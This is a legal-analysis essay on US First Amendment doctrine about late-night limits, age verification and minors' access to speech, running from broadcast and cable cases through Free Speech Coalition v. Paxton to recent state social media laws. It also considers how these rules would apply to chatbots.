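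A dissenting judge in *Action for Children's Television v. Federal Communications Commission* objected that any time-based ban intrudes substantially on adults' rights and makes the government a censor. Chief Judge Harry Edwards, also dissenting, argued that helping parents conflicts with shielding children from indecency, because the ban overrides parents who would let their children watch. Judge Buckley, writing for the majority, answered that those parents could rent a video.

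Buckley accepted a midnight start in principle but struck it down because of the exception for public stations. Neither Congress nor the FCC had explained why an indecent program at 10:30 p.m. would be safer for children on a public station than on a commercial one. The court ordered a 10 p.m. start for all stations, and the FCC (1995) changed its rules effective August 28 of that year. RCFP's *Court upholds regulation of indecent broadcasts*, a report from a US press-freedom group, pointed out that Congress could still impose midnight on all stations. Congress has not done so, so the 10 p.m. start, which resulted more from a drafting mistake than from evidence about children's bedtimes, still applies.

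### Telephone messages

The FCC also tried to limit the hours of "dial-a-porn", recorded sexual messages that callers paid to hear. New York City alone had six to seven million of these calls a month in early 1985. The FCC's first rules protected companies from prosecution if they operated only between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. Eastern time. A federal appeals court set this option aside in 1984 because it cut adults off during the day, while teenagers could still call from any telephone at night.

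The FCC then turned to methods that checked each caller. Companies could require a credit card, or an access code that they mailed out after screening a written application for age. They could also scramble the message and sell descramblers only to adults. In 1988 the appeals court called this set of methods "feasible and effective". That same year, Congress nevertheless banned indecent commercial messages for callers of every age.

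The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the ban on indecent telephone messages in *Sable Communications of California, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989). The government relied on *Pacifica*, which the justices called "emphatically narrow". Callers have to dial a number to hear a recorded message, so it does not surprise them as a broadcast can. The government also argued that some children would get around access codes and credit card checks, but it had no evidence that they would.

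### Cable television

Cable was a harder case. Like broadcasting, it brings a stream of programs into the home, and a child can switch it on. But the cable company knows which households subscribe and can send different programs to different households.

*Denver Area Educational Telecommunications Consortium v. FCC* (1996) concerned a rule that moved speech to a separate channel instead of a later hour. Cable operators had to lease some channels to outside programmers. If they carried patently offensive sexual programs on those channels, a 1992 law required them to put the programs on a single channel and block it until a subscriber asked for it in writing, after which they had up to 30 days to unblock it. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement. Justice Breyer pointed out that a subscriber could not decide one evening to watch a single program, and that some people would be afraid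 of appearing on a list of those who had asked. Lockboxes, or blocking for the households that wanted it, would burden viewers less.

*Pacifica* had some influence in *Denver Area*. Breyer thought cable was about as accessible to children as broadcasting, and the Court upheld a provision that let operators refuse to carry indecent programs on leased channels. But it struck down a requirement that operators segregate and block those programs.

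Congress had meanwhile passed another cable rule, Section 505 of a 1996 law, to deal with a fault called signal bleed. Cable operators scrambled the channels of Playboy and similar companies so that only paying subscribers could watch, but cheap scrambling let some pictures and sound leak into other homes. Section 505 required operators to scramble sexually explicit channels completely or show them only when few children were likely to be watching, which the FCC set as 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Better scrambling was expensive, and in one survey 69 percent of operators chose the late hours. Households had been watching 30 to 50 percent of their adult programming before 10 p.m. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), lawyers for the channels also argued that two-thirds of US households had no minors.

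In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down section 505 by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the deciding difference between cable and broadcasting was that a cable system can block a channel for a single household. Section 504 of the same law already required operators to do this free for any subscriber who asked. Blocking on request protected children at every hour, including after 10 p.m., without restricting what other households could watch.

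The government's best evidence was that fewer than 0.5 percent of cable subscribers requested full blocking between March 1996 and May 1997, when section 504 was the only blocking rule in effect. Kennedy thought this could mean that blocking worked badly, that parents had not heard of it, or that signal bleed was not much of a problem. To save section 505, the government had to prove that blocking would not work even if operators publicized it properly, and it had not. It had estimated that 29.5 million children lived in homes where signal bleed was possible, but had never surveyed how many homes actually received it. Kennedy considered the evidence evenly balanced at best, so the government lost.

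Breyer, dissenting, thought the low number showed the power of defaults. Section 504 protected only households that opted out, while section 505 protected every household that did not opt in. To use section 504, parents had to learn that it existed, find out what their child was watching, get through to the cable company and wait for a device that sometimes failed. One witness described three weeks of phone calls. Breyer also noted that if more than 6 percent of subscribers asked for blocking, the cost would force Playboy off the air, so the majority's milder alternative could protect large numbers of children only by removing the channel for everyone.

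Breyer was probably right that many parents had not deliberately left the channels unblocked. But his description of section 505 as a default does not fit what most operators did. Under a default, an adult who opts in gets the channel, but where operators had limited the channel to late hours, even adults who had asked and paid for it lost it for sixteen hours a day.

### When a time limit fits

These cases support the general principle that time limits suit shared channels, where nobody can separate the children from the adults in the audience, but are a poor fit where each recipient can be screened. The Court has not stated the principle in quite this form. On a shared channel, any rule that keeps a program from children also keeps it from adults, so restricting it only at certain hours is one of the milder options. Where a company can check a single caller or block a single household,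 a time limit keeps speech from adults who could have received it. The majority in the 2025 Texas case read *Sable* and *Playboy* more narrowly, as cases about laws that banned speech for adults, but that reading doesn't make time limits any better suited to media where each recipient can be screened.

A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user. If a 40-year-old signed in to her own account asks for an explicit love scene at 3 p.m., making her wait until 10 p.m. protects no child, because no child would have received the answer. A state that imposed such hours on chatbots would have a weaker case than Congress had in *Playboy*, where pictures were leaking into nonsubscribers' homes.

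Logged-out use is a harder case, since the company has no account to examine and the person typing may be 12. It is still more like the telephone than radio, because the user has opened the site and typed a request, and a refusal affects only that user. The company can also invite the user to sign in, which lets it separate adults from minors without blocking a topic for everyone until night. It still needs a default for people who stay logged out.

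When a parent and a 13-year-old share an account, the company, like the cable operator in *Playboy*, can identify the household but not the person using the service. By the reasoning in that case, a control the parent can set, such as a separate profile with a PIN, is better than fixed hours for everyone. Time of day would also be poor evidence of who is typing if today's teenagers stay up as late as those in the 1990s figures. A shared classroom account is easier to handle, because the school knows its users are pupils and can apply stricter rules to the whole account.

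A voice assistant in a kitchen may be the closest analogy to radio, because a small child can overhear an answer meant for an adult. But an adult asked for the answer and can stop it, so the case for limiting such answers to certain hours is weaker than it was for the broadcast of Carlin's monologue.

### Limits on a minor's own time

The broadcasting rules restricted when anyone, including adults, could receive certain speech. Virginia's SB 854 instead restricted how long minors under 16 could spend on speech of almost any kind, with a default limit of one hour a day that a parent could raise or lower. Social media platforms had to use commercially reasonable methods to find out which users were under 16. Adults had no time limit once the platform had established that they were not under 16.

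SB 854 sorts users by age, so it avoids the main problem with the cable and telephone rules, but the speech it withholds is protected for minors too. In *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted a preliminary injunction to NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube.

Giles found the law content-based, although Virginia called it a neutral limit on time. The law exempted services that consisted mainly of news, sports, entertainment, online shopping or material the provider had chosen, so whether the limit applied depended partly on a service's subject matter. A minor could watch a long religious program on a streaming service but needed a parent's consent to watch more than an hour of a church service on YouTube.

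Virginia also compared its law to Scalia's concert-promoter example in *Brown*. Giles rejected the comparison because the promoter would be enforcing a prohibition that parents had made, while Virginia had made the prohibition itself and let parents veto it.

Giles accepted that protecting children from the harms of social media was a compelling interest, but thought Virginia had less restrictive options, such as an advertising campaign to teach parents how to use existing controls. Virginia replied that parents were not using those controls. Giles answered, citing *Playboy*, that the question was whether less restrictive alternatives existed, not whether SB 854 would work. That reading of *Playboy* is incomplete, because courts must also consider whether the alternative would be effective. Low use is relevant evidence of that, though the 0.5 percent figure was not enough for the government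 in that case. Virginia probably still had too little evidence, because it would have needed to show that parents would ignore the controls even after a serious effort to publicize them.

Giles thought the law would probably fail intermediate scrutiny as well. It required age checks for adults, and it exempted online games even though Virginia's stated concern was addiction and the World Health Organization recognizes a gaming disorder. Virginia could extend the law to games, but adults would still face age checks.

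A time limit for minors suits addiction better than a late-night limit on topics would. Virginia's expert, a pediatrician whose evidence NetChoice did not dispute, linked excessive use to anxiety, depression and self-harm. If the amount of use causes these harms, limiting it makes sense. But SB 854 counted each service separately, so a 14-year-old could spend five hours a day across five apps without anyone's permission.

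In August 2026 a divided federal appeals court refused to let Virginia enforce the law, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). At a hearing, one of the court's judges told Virginia's lawyer that the law had a "big brother atmosphere", as Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits* reported. By contrast, the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to Georgia's social media law in October, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). Georgia's law requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can have an account. If a state may require that, it is hard to see why it may not require consent for a second hour, unless the wording of the two laws or the way NetChoice challenged them explains the difference.

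## How far may adults be burdened by age checks?

Unlike rules that confine speech to late-night hours, checking each recipient's age lets adults have the speech at any time. But adults must first prove their age, which can cost money, reveal their identity or deter them altogether. In the 1990s Congress passed two laws that made sexual material online a crime but gave a defense to people who checked ages. The Supreme Court ruled against both. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that made age checks compulsory.

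### The Communications Decency Act

The Communications Decency Act (CDA) of 1996 made it a crime to knowingly send an "obscene or indecent" message to someone under 18. It also made it a crime to send or display "patently offensive" material about sexual or excretory activities or organs where someone under 18 could see it. The ban on display was very broad because minors could access almost anything on a public web page.

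Under the Communications Decency Act, speakers had a defense if they asked for a credit card or an adult identification number, or took other effective steps in good faith to keep minors out. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Supreme Court found that this defense helped few speakers. It covered some commercial pornographers, who already asked for credit cards, but most people who published without charging could not afford to check ages. The government also had no evidence that the checks stopped minors from posing as adults.

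The government suggested that speakers could label indecent messages so that parents' software would block them. But the defense required speakers to take effective steps, the software did not yet exist, and a speaker could not know whether a recipient would use it. Someone running a free discussion group could avoid legal risk only by keeping everything fit for children, the same flaw as in Michigan's law in *Butler*. The Court's 2025 opinion called the age-check defense "illusory" for this reason.

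The government also pointed out that the first crime required the speaker to know that a recipient was under 18. Justice Stevens, writing for seven justices, answered that most online forums were open to everyone, so anyone who disliked a conversation could announce that a child had joined it. The adults would then have to stop or risk prosecution.

The CDA covered far more than pornography. Congress never defined "indecent", and it took only the "patently offensive" part from the obscenity test. Because it left out that test's exception for works with serious value, the law could reach nude art or a discussion of prison rape. It also made no exception for parents, although New York's law in *Ginsberg* had let them buy the magazines for their children. Stevens wrote that a father who emailed birth-control information to his 17-year-old at college could go to prison if the college town found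 the information offensive.

In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, all nine justices agreed that the ban on display was invalid, but O'Connor (1997), joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, would have kept part of the CDA. She saw the law as an attempt to create "adult zones" online. Zones work in a town because a child has to enter a strip club to see the show and cannot hide his age at the door. In 1997 most of the internet had no such age check. O'Connor expected that to change as more sites adopted "gateway" technology, a screen that asks for proof of age, but she thought the Court had to judge the law by the internet as it then existed.

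Justice O'Connor would have upheld the Communications Decency Act where one adult writes only to people he knows are minors, because restricting those messages keeps nothing from other adults. Once a second adult is in the chat room, she thought, the law is like one that bans a bookseller from selling pornographic magazines to anyone while a child is in the shop.

### The Child Online Protection Act

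Congress tried again in 1998 with the much narrower Child Online Protection Act (COPA). It applied only to people who published on the web as a business, and only to material that was obscene for minors under a version of the full three-part test. Violators faced up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine. As under the CDA, publishers who checked ages had a defense.

The challengers included Powell's Bookstores, Salon, the *Philadelphia Gay News*, the Sexual Health Network and the publisher of Urban Dictionary, according to the caption of the Third Circuit's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey* (2008), a later appeal in the same case. They were not mainly pornographers. A federal judge blocked the law in early 1999, and the Supreme Court left that order in place by a 5–4 vote in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004).

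The government accepted that strict scrutiny applied, so it had to prove that no less restrictive method would work as well. The challengers proposed filters, programs that parents install to block pornography on a child's computer. Justice Kennedy reasoned that filters restrict less speech because they don't affect adults without children, and adults with children can turn them off. Neither group has to give a website a name or card number. Promoting filters also creates no criminal liability, so publishers have no reason to censor themselves.

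Kennedy thought filters might also protect children better. One witness had estimated that 40 percent of the material came from abroad, where COPA could not reach it, and American publishers could move there. Some minors had their own credit cards and could use them to pass an age check. Filters could also block email and other services outside the web. A commission that Congress created in COPA scored the effectiveness of server-based filters at 7.4 and filters on the user's own computer at 6.5, compared with 5.9 for adult identification numbers and 5.5 for credit card checks.

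These scores are weak evidence, since they did not measure how many children each method kept away from pornography. The trial judge had no figures for how often filters blocked harmless pages or missed harmful ones. But the government had the burden of proof, so the gap in the evidence counted against it.

Justice Breyer, dissenting, objected that filters were already on sale and children were still finding pornography. He thought the Court should have asked what COPA would add. Kennedy replied that almost any restriction adds something, so nearly every law would pass such a test. He also thought Congress could do much more to promote filters, for example by giving schools and libraries incentives to use them. Kennedy explained why the test is strict, but his approach lets a court compare an actual law with a campaign to promote filters that nobody has run. He also did not address the possibility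 that filters and age checks together would protect more children than filters alone.

The case then went back for a month-long trial in late 2006. In March 2007 the trial judge found filters less restrictive and more effective than COPA and permanently barred the law's enforcement, according to Stanford CIS (2008), a law school center. Experts for both sides now estimated that about half of the web was overseas, according to the challengers' lawyer, Hansen, in *Statement of Chris Hansen on ACLU v. Mukasey*. The appeals court agreed with the trial judge in July 2008. It also held the law too broad and too vague, according to FindLaw's *Am. Civil Liberties Union v. Mukasey* (2008).

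On January 21, 2009, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's last appeal, as Media Coalition's *ACLU v. Mukasey* records. The government had never enforced COPA, according to JURIST's *Child Online Protection Act dead after high court declines to hear DOJ appeal* (2009). The Court gave no reasons, and refusing to hear a case does not decide who was right. It therefore never finally decided whether COPA was constitutional, which later made it easier for Texas to argue that the question was still open.

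### What Texas required

Texas passed H.B. 1181 in 2023. It covers any business that knowingly publishes a website where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, under a definition much like COPA's. The business must verify that each visitor is at least 18, using either government-issued identification or "transactional data", such as job or mortgage records. It can do this itself or hire another company. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each day of violation, and up to $250,000 more if minors get access as a result.

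H.B. 1181 does not apply to most social media, which falls below its one-third threshold. The threshold is based on the proportion of sexual material, not the amount, so a large platform can carry far more pornography than a small pornographic site without having to check users' ages. The law also exempts search engines.

When the Supreme Court decided *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on June 27, 2025, at least 21 other states had age-check laws similar to the Texas law at issue. Justice Thomas wrote for six justices. Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, disputed nearly every step of his argument, but all nine justices accepted the premises that minors have no right to material that is obscene for them, that adults have a right to most of it, and that Texas had a compelling interest in keeping it from children.

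### Does a power to bar minors include a power to check everyone?

Thomas reasoned that a power to do something includes the ordinary means of doing it. Texas may bar minors from this material, and to do so it must find out who is a minor. He noted that a shopkeeper can rarely tell a 16-year-old from a 17-year-old by sight, and a website cannot see its visitors. Texans must already prove their age to buy alcohol, tobacco, fireworks or a lottery ticket.

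Kagan answered that adults have a First Amendment right to this speech but not to fireworks, so a state's power to keep the speech from minors doesn't automatically include a power to make adults identify themselves. Whether it does should depend on how heavy the burden is and how much the state needs to impose it.

Thomas had better examples than fireworks, and Kagan did not address them. Texas also asks for proof of age to vote, marry or get a handgun license, and adults have constitutional rights to those things. These examples show that a state can sometimes ask for proof of age before someone exercises a right, but not that it may do so without a strong justification, because courts review burdens on voting and marriage too. They also concern activities that put a person's name on an official record anyway, whereas before these laws an adult could read or watch almost anything in private.

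### Do adults have a right to avoid the check?

If adults have a right to the material and an age check burdens that right, the usual rule for content-based laws requires strict scrutiny. Thomas avoided this by defining the right more narrowly. He held that adults have a right to see the material, but not without proving their age. On this view, the speech is partly protected but "unprotected to the extent the State seeks only to verify age".

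Kagan called this circular because the Court was supposed to decide whether the check violated adults' rights, but had defined the right as already subject to the check. Thomas said her reasoning was circular too, because it assumed that the check interfered with adults' speech, which was the point in dispute. He added that the Court had reviewed the conviction in *Ginsberg* under the most lenient test even though the defendant was an adult.

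*Ginsberg* supports Thomas's argument less than he suggests, because no adult in that case had trouble buying a magazine. The decision shows that an adult has no right to supply this material to minors, but it doesn't settle what a state may demand from an adult who wants it for himself. Thomas acknowledged elsewhere in his opinion that the Court had not squarely addressed that question in 1968.

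### The comparison with burning a draft card

To justify intermediate scrutiny for the age check, Thomas relied on *United States v. O'Brien*, the draft-card case. The law in that case punished an unprotected act and affected protest only incidentally. Thomas argued that H.B. 1181 likewise directly regulates an unprotected activity, getting material that is obscene for minors without proving one's age, and only incidentally affects adults who want to prove their age to view it.

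Kagan thought the comparison failed because the law against burning draft cards applied whether or not the burning expressed anything. David O'Brien would have broken it even if he had burned his draft card alone in his kitchen. The Court had taken the same approach to a ban on sleeping in parks, when it was applied to people protesting about homelessness, and to a ban on public nudity, when it was applied to nude dancers. Those laws also covered conduct that expressed nothing. H.B. 1181 applies only to websites, and only because of the content they show.

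Thomas replied that when speech is unprotected in one respect, the law can treat that feature as if it were not speech. He cited a 1992 case for this principle, which explains why a state can punish fraud without passing strict scrutiny even though it has to look at what the fraudster said. But fraud is unprotected whoever hears it, while the First Amendment protects an adult's right to watch a legal film. Kagan has the better argument about *O'Brien*. The majority's result depends on its earlier claim that adults have no right to avoid the check, and *O'Brien* offers little support for that result if the claim is rejected.

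### Were the older laws bans?

Kagan also argued that the Court had already settled the question. It had applied strict scrutiny in *Sable*, *Reno*, *Playboy* and *Ashcroft*, and each time the government had been trying to keep sexual material from children through a law that also burdened adults. In *Ashcroft*, the three justices who wrote or joined the main dissent also accepted strict scrutiny, and only Justice Scalia rejected it.

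Thomas distinguished all four cases by saying that those laws banned speech for adults, while H.B. 1181 lets adults have it once they prove their age. This is plainly right about *Sable*, where Congress had prohibited indecent telephone messages for callers of any age. It is harder to accept for *Playboy*, where cable channels could still show their programs from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Kagan asked whether a park that closes at night has banned visitors. The *Playboy* Court itself said that the law was not a complete prohibition, and that content-based burdens must pass the same test as bans.

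Thomas dismissed that statement as unnecessary to the decision in *Playboy*. He also limited it to fully protected speech. *Playboy* concerned indecent speech, a broader category than material that is obscene for minors, so in his view courts could apply a less demanding test to a burden on the narrower category.

The laws in *Reno* and *Ashcroft* are closer to H.B. 1181, because both let publishers avoid punishment by checking ages.

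| | CDA (1996) | COPA (1998) | Texas H.B. 1181 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech covered | Indecent or patently offensive, even if it has serious value | Obscene for minors | Websites with more than a third of their material obscene for minors |
| Who must comply | Anyone online | Commercial web publishers | Commercial websites |
| Punishment | Criminal | Criminal | Civil penalties |
| Role of the age check | A defense for the publisher to prove | A defense for the publisher to prove | The state must prove that the check was missing |
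| Test the Court applied | Strict scrutiny | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |

Thomas could say that under the CDA many speakers had no workable way to check ages, so the defense did not save them from a ban. That argument does not work for COPA, which covered only businesses and much the same material as H.B. 1181, so he relied instead on the burden of proof. Suppose a website asks every visitor for a passport. Under COPA, a prosecutor could still have charged the owner, because the crime consisted of posting the material, and the owner would have had to prove in court that he checked ages. Under the Texas law, the missing check is an element of the violation, so the state must allege and prove it before the site has to defend itself.

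Kagan thought that who has the burden of proof made only "a smidge" of difference. Judges and juries can usually tell whether a site checks ages, so the burden will decide a case only when the evidence is evenly balanced.

Her point is right about verdicts, but publishers also care about being charged. In *Ashcroft*, Kennedy warned that people might censor themselves to avoid a trial, and Stevens wrote that publishers who complied fully could still end up in court. So the difference between COPA and H.B. 1181 was real. But Kennedy raised the risk of prosecution as a practical reason for keeping COPA on hold during the case. He didn't say it was why strict scrutiny applied, and he never suggested that a law without that risk would get an easier test.

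Thomas's last reason for setting aside the two internet cases was their age. In 1999, two in five American households had internet access, mostly by dial-up. By 2024, 95 percent of teenagers had access to a smartphone, and in 2019 alone Pornhub published 1.36 million hours of new video. Kagan agreed that such changes mattered, but only to whether a law passes the test. In her view, better age checks and easier access to pornography might help Texas show that no milder measure would work, but they did not excuse it from having to show that.

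### How the law passed intermediate scrutiny

Everyone accepted Texas's interest in protecting children, so Thomas only had to decide whether H.B. 1181 advanced that interest without burdening adults too much. He held that the law advanced it, because minors could get around an age limit more easily if nobody checked. He thought the burden on adults was acceptable because the law used familiar methods. Online gambling, alcohol and car rental companies rely on the same kinds of proof, and some pornographic sites had been checking identity documents since the 1990s.

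Texas did not have to choose the least restrictive method, so it did not matter that the state could have promoted filters or told internet providers to block adult sites unless a household asked for access. The challengers also argued that children would find the same material on social media and through search engines. A similar gap had been enough to defeat California's video game law, which left out other violent media, but intermediate scrutiny lets a state address one part of a problem at a time. Thomas also thought it reasonable to start with sites that specialize in pornography.

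Intermediate scrutiny still places some limit on how far a state can burden adults. Texas conceded that it could not make adults produce a sworn statement from a biological parent, and Thomas used this as an example of a sham requirement that would fail the test. That example is so extreme that it gives little guidance about ordinary requirements. The opinion doesn't address whether a state could demand a new identity check at every visit or accept only a passport.

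### How a careful law could pass the harder test

Kagan thought that a law like H.B. 1181 might survive strict scrutiny. Any law that keeps children away from online pornography will inconvenience some adults, so she would not have required a method that didn't burden adults at all. Texas argued that filters are far less effective than age checks. In her view, if Texas could prove that, a court would stop considering filters and ask only whether another kind of age check would work as well and be less intrusive.

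Her objections suggest that a careful law would require proof of age only for pages that are obscene for minors. It would count material as obscene for minors only if it is obscene for all of them, including 17-year-olds. It would also accept the least revealing method that works, which might be a face scan that estimates age without requiring a name. The majority did not decide what H.B. 1181 required on any of these points.

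Thomas worried that strict scrutiny would also threaten age checks in shops, which most states require for pornography and which nobody had seriously challenged since *Ginsberg*. Kagan accused him of choosing the result first and the test afterward. That describes the opinion fairly, since Thomas openly argues from the need to protect in-person checks. But a judge has some reason to doubt a test that would threaten a practice nobody objects to. Thomas's argument is weaker when he likens online checks to in-person ones, because a clerk glances at a license and hands it back, while a website receives data that it could store or lose.

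### What adults actually pay

Kagan listed several burdens that the majority treated lightly. The trial court had found that checking ages cost a website at least $40,000 for every 100,000 verifications, or 40 cents each. That is trivial for a site that sells subscriptions, but it could exceed what a free site earns from a one-time visitor. Texas itself told the Court that the expense had driven one major operator out of the state. Because the company chose to leave, the law treats this as a burden rather than a ban, but adults in Texas still lost access to its site.

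On privacy, Thomas wrote that websites and the companies they hire have "every incentive" to reassure users. H.B. 1181 also forbids them to keep identifying information, although he did not rely on this. Kagan worried that a site might sell the data, hackers might steal it, or someone might subpoena it. Companies with an incentive to protect data can still be breached, and the ban on keeping it helps only if they obey. A method that never collects a name would address the problem more directly. The majority did not decide whether Texas allowed face scans, because it thought the documents and records that the law did allow were good enough.

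Thomas gave even less weight to embarrassment. He cited a 2003 case about public libraries, in which four justices thought an adult could be expected to ask a librarian to unblock a website. He also said that pornography had always carried a stigma, which had never excused the industry from valid laws. But the better comparison is the 1996 cable case, *Denver Area*, in which the Court worried about viewers who feared appearing on a list. A person who uploads a driver's license to a pornographic site has to trust a company he may know nothing about, rather than tell one librarian about one page.

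The Court had no figure for how many adults stay away because of age checks. Justice Thomas inferred that the checks were not an insurmountable obstacle because some pornographic sites had long used them. That evidence covers only people who agreed to be checked, not those who left, whose speech the law burdens most.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing evidence. It compares Google searches in states with age-verification laws against a weighted mix of states without them. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, had fallen by about half. Searches for a large rival that did not comply had risen by about half, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state, by about a quarter.

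Search data don't separate adults from minors or record whether a search led to a visit, so these figures can't measure how many children the laws protected or how many adults gave up. They do suggest that many users moved to sites that didn't ask for proof of age. That helps Texas's case that the burden on adults is light, since those who switched kept their access to pornography, but it weakens the case that the law protects children, since a 15-year-old could switch just as easily.

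The findings probably would not have changed the result under intermediate scrutiny, where the law only has to achieve something that Texas would not achieve without it, but they could have mattered a great deal under strict scrutiny. A filter on a child's phone can block sites that ignore Texas law as well as sites that obey it. Kennedy made this argument about foreign websites in 2004. Texas could still answer that a filter protects only children whose parents install it.

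### What the Court decided

*Paxton* held that a state may require adults to prove their age before they see material that is obscene for minors on a commercial website, and that courts should review that requirement under intermediate scrutiny. It approved government identification and transactional data as forms of proof. Because the plaintiffs challenged the law on its face, particular applications of it can still be challenged.

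The ruling quickly affected Indiana's law, which is nearly identical to Texas's. The Congressional Research Service reported in August 2025 that a federal appeals court had ordered a decision in favor of the Indiana law. The Service also expected the ruling's reasoning to apply to a federal law if Congress passed one.

The Court did not decide whether a state may require proof of age for a site's harmless pages along with its sexual ones, how small a share of sexual material would still justify checking every visitor, or which kinds of proof would be too intrusive. It also did not approve age checks for speech that minors have a right to receive. Thomas agreed with Kagan that a content-based burden on fully protected speech faces the same scrutiny as a ban.

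## Does the power to check ages reach speech that is not sexual?

In *Paxton*, minors had no right to see the material behind the age check, but they have a right to most of what a chatbot writes if courts treat its answers like other speech. A 15-year-old might ask a chatbot to compare two candidates for governor, list the side effects of an antidepressant or help with a story about a suicide, and none of the answers would be obscene for minors.

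OpenAI's teen tier changes answers on several subjects, but only the more explicit sexual roleplay is likely to count as the kind of speech that *Paxton* was about. To require age checks for the rest, a state would need courts to extend the decision to speech that minors may lawfully receive. Judges disagree about whether it applies to such speech, so far mostly in cases about social media and app stores. The dispute doesn't affect OpenAI's freedom to check ages voluntarily.

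### Two readings of *Paxton*

On the narrow reading, *Paxton* covers only material that is obscene for minors. Justice Thomas upheld the age check as a way for Texas to exercise its power to keep such material from minors. A state has no similar power to keep a 15-year-old from reading about antidepressants, so an age check there would have no valid prohibition to enforce. Thomas's claim that adults had no right to avoid the check also depends on the state's power to keep the material from minors.

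*Brown* also supports the narrow reading. California's law let minors play any violent game a parent was willing to buy, so it worked much like a parental consent rule. The Court still applied strict scrutiny, and *Paxton* did not overrule *Brown*.

On the broad reading, age checks and parental consent are ordinary regulation that burdens speech only incidentally. Its defenders can accept that teenagers have a right to read the news and still argue that content-neutral laws already get intermediate scrutiny, and that after *Paxton* a duty to prove one's age is not a heavy enough burden to change that. On this view, if Texas may check ages for one disfavored kind of speech under intermediate scrutiny, a state that checks ages for every account, regardless of topic, should not face a stricter test, because its law gives officials less opportunity to suppress ideas they dislike.

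Defenders of these laws also argue from contract law. A 13-year-old who opens an account agrees to terms that may let a company track her location and sell advertising based on it. States have long limited the contracts that children can make, and requiring a parent's consent looks like another such limit.

The narrow reading better describes what *Paxton* decided, since Thomas's argument depends on the premise about minors. But the argument from neutrality relies on an older rule instead, and needs *Paxton* only to show that age checks don't make a neutral law suspect. Its weak point is the amount of speech involved. An age check on a pornographic site affects adults who want pornography, while a check on every social media account affects nearly everyone, including people who want to discuss their health or politics anonymously. Intermediate scrutiny still requires a state to justify that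 difference.

### Florida's law on "addictive features"

Florida's HB 3 bars children under 14 from having accounts on social media platforms with certain "addictive features". Fourteen- and 15-year-olds need a parent's consent, and the platforms must check ages. A federal judge blocked HB 3 in June 2025. That November, a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, decided that the state would probably win its appeal.

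The majority accepted that HB 3 restricts protected expression, but it applied intermediate scrutiny because the law identifies platforms by their features, not their subject matter. It cited *Paxton* for the point that an age check does not automatically trigger strict scrutiny, because such a check does not ban speech to adults. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, objects that the judges applied *Paxton* outside its context of sexual material. They did apply it more broadly, but their main reason for using intermediate scrutiny was that the law was content-neutral.

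Judge Rosenbaum, dissenting, called HB 3 a categorical ban on minors' speech on the covered platforms. She also thought the law was content-based, because it covers a platform only if users can speak to each other publicly. This second argument is weaker, because public conversation is a form of speech, not a topic, and even the trial judge who blocked the law had agreed that it was content-neutral.

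Her first argument is harder to dismiss. HB 3 bars a 13-year-old from posting about any subject. The trial judge called the law an "extraordinarily blunt instrument" for that reason, and noted that it probably kept children under 14 from having accounts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat. He too used intermediate scrutiny, so the choice of test did not settle this case. The two courts disagreed partly about parental controls, which the trial judge saw as an alternative to the ban. The appeals court answered that Florida had acted because it found that those controls weren't working.

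### Nebraska's exemption for career sites

Nebraska's LB 383 requires social media companies to check the age of anyone who wants an account and to get a parent's consent for anyone under 18. In *NetChoice v. Hilgers* (2026), Judge John Gerrard of the District of Nebraska blocked both requirements on June 27, days before they were to take effect.

Gerrard applied strict scrutiny because of the law's exemptions, especially one for sites that mainly offer "career development opportunities". A platform could escape the law by switching its subject to careers, without changing its design or adding parental controls. He also noted that the state's attorney general had told legislators about the need to keep minors from material on drug use, body dysmorphia and suicide, much of which the First Amendment protects.

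Nebraska had better evidence than California did in *Brown*. Its expert linked rising social media use to depression, self-harm and eating disorders, and blamed personalized feeds in particular. Gerrard accepted that data supported the claim of a mental health crisis. But LB 383 covered nearly every site where account holders can post to each other, including Dreamwidth and Nextdoor, which do not use personalized feeds. He thought the law restricted too much harmless speech to pass even intermediate scrutiny.

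Nebraska also relied on parental authority. Gerrard countered by citing a 2003 decision in which his own appeals court struck down a local rule on violent video games and held that a government cannot silence protected speech by "wrapping itself in the cloak of parental authority". He conceded that Nebraska had more reason than California to say that parents needed help, because the games industry had an effective rating system, whereas minors can easily lie about their age to a social media site and avoid their parents' settings.

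LB 383 also gives parents tools to supervise a child's account, including a way to read every message the child sends or receives. Gerrard left those tools in force because NetChoice had not shown that they were unconstitutional. Nebraska may therefore require a company to let parents read a 17-year-old's private messages, even though it may not require parental permission to open the account.

The Florida and Nebraska rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Judge Gerrard accepted that a law aimed at addictive features might be content-neutral, but faulted Nebraska for not writing one. Virginia's one-hour limit had already faced the same objection because it exempted news and sports.

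Nebraska's legislature modeled its law on Louisiana's and Tennessee's, which courts have treated differently. In December 2025 a federal judge permanently barred Louisiana from enforcing its law against certain NetChoice members. That injunction followed a final judgment, so it carries more weight than the preliminary one in Nebraska. Louisiana has appealed to the Fifth Circuit. In Tennessee, a judge refused to issue a preliminary injunction.

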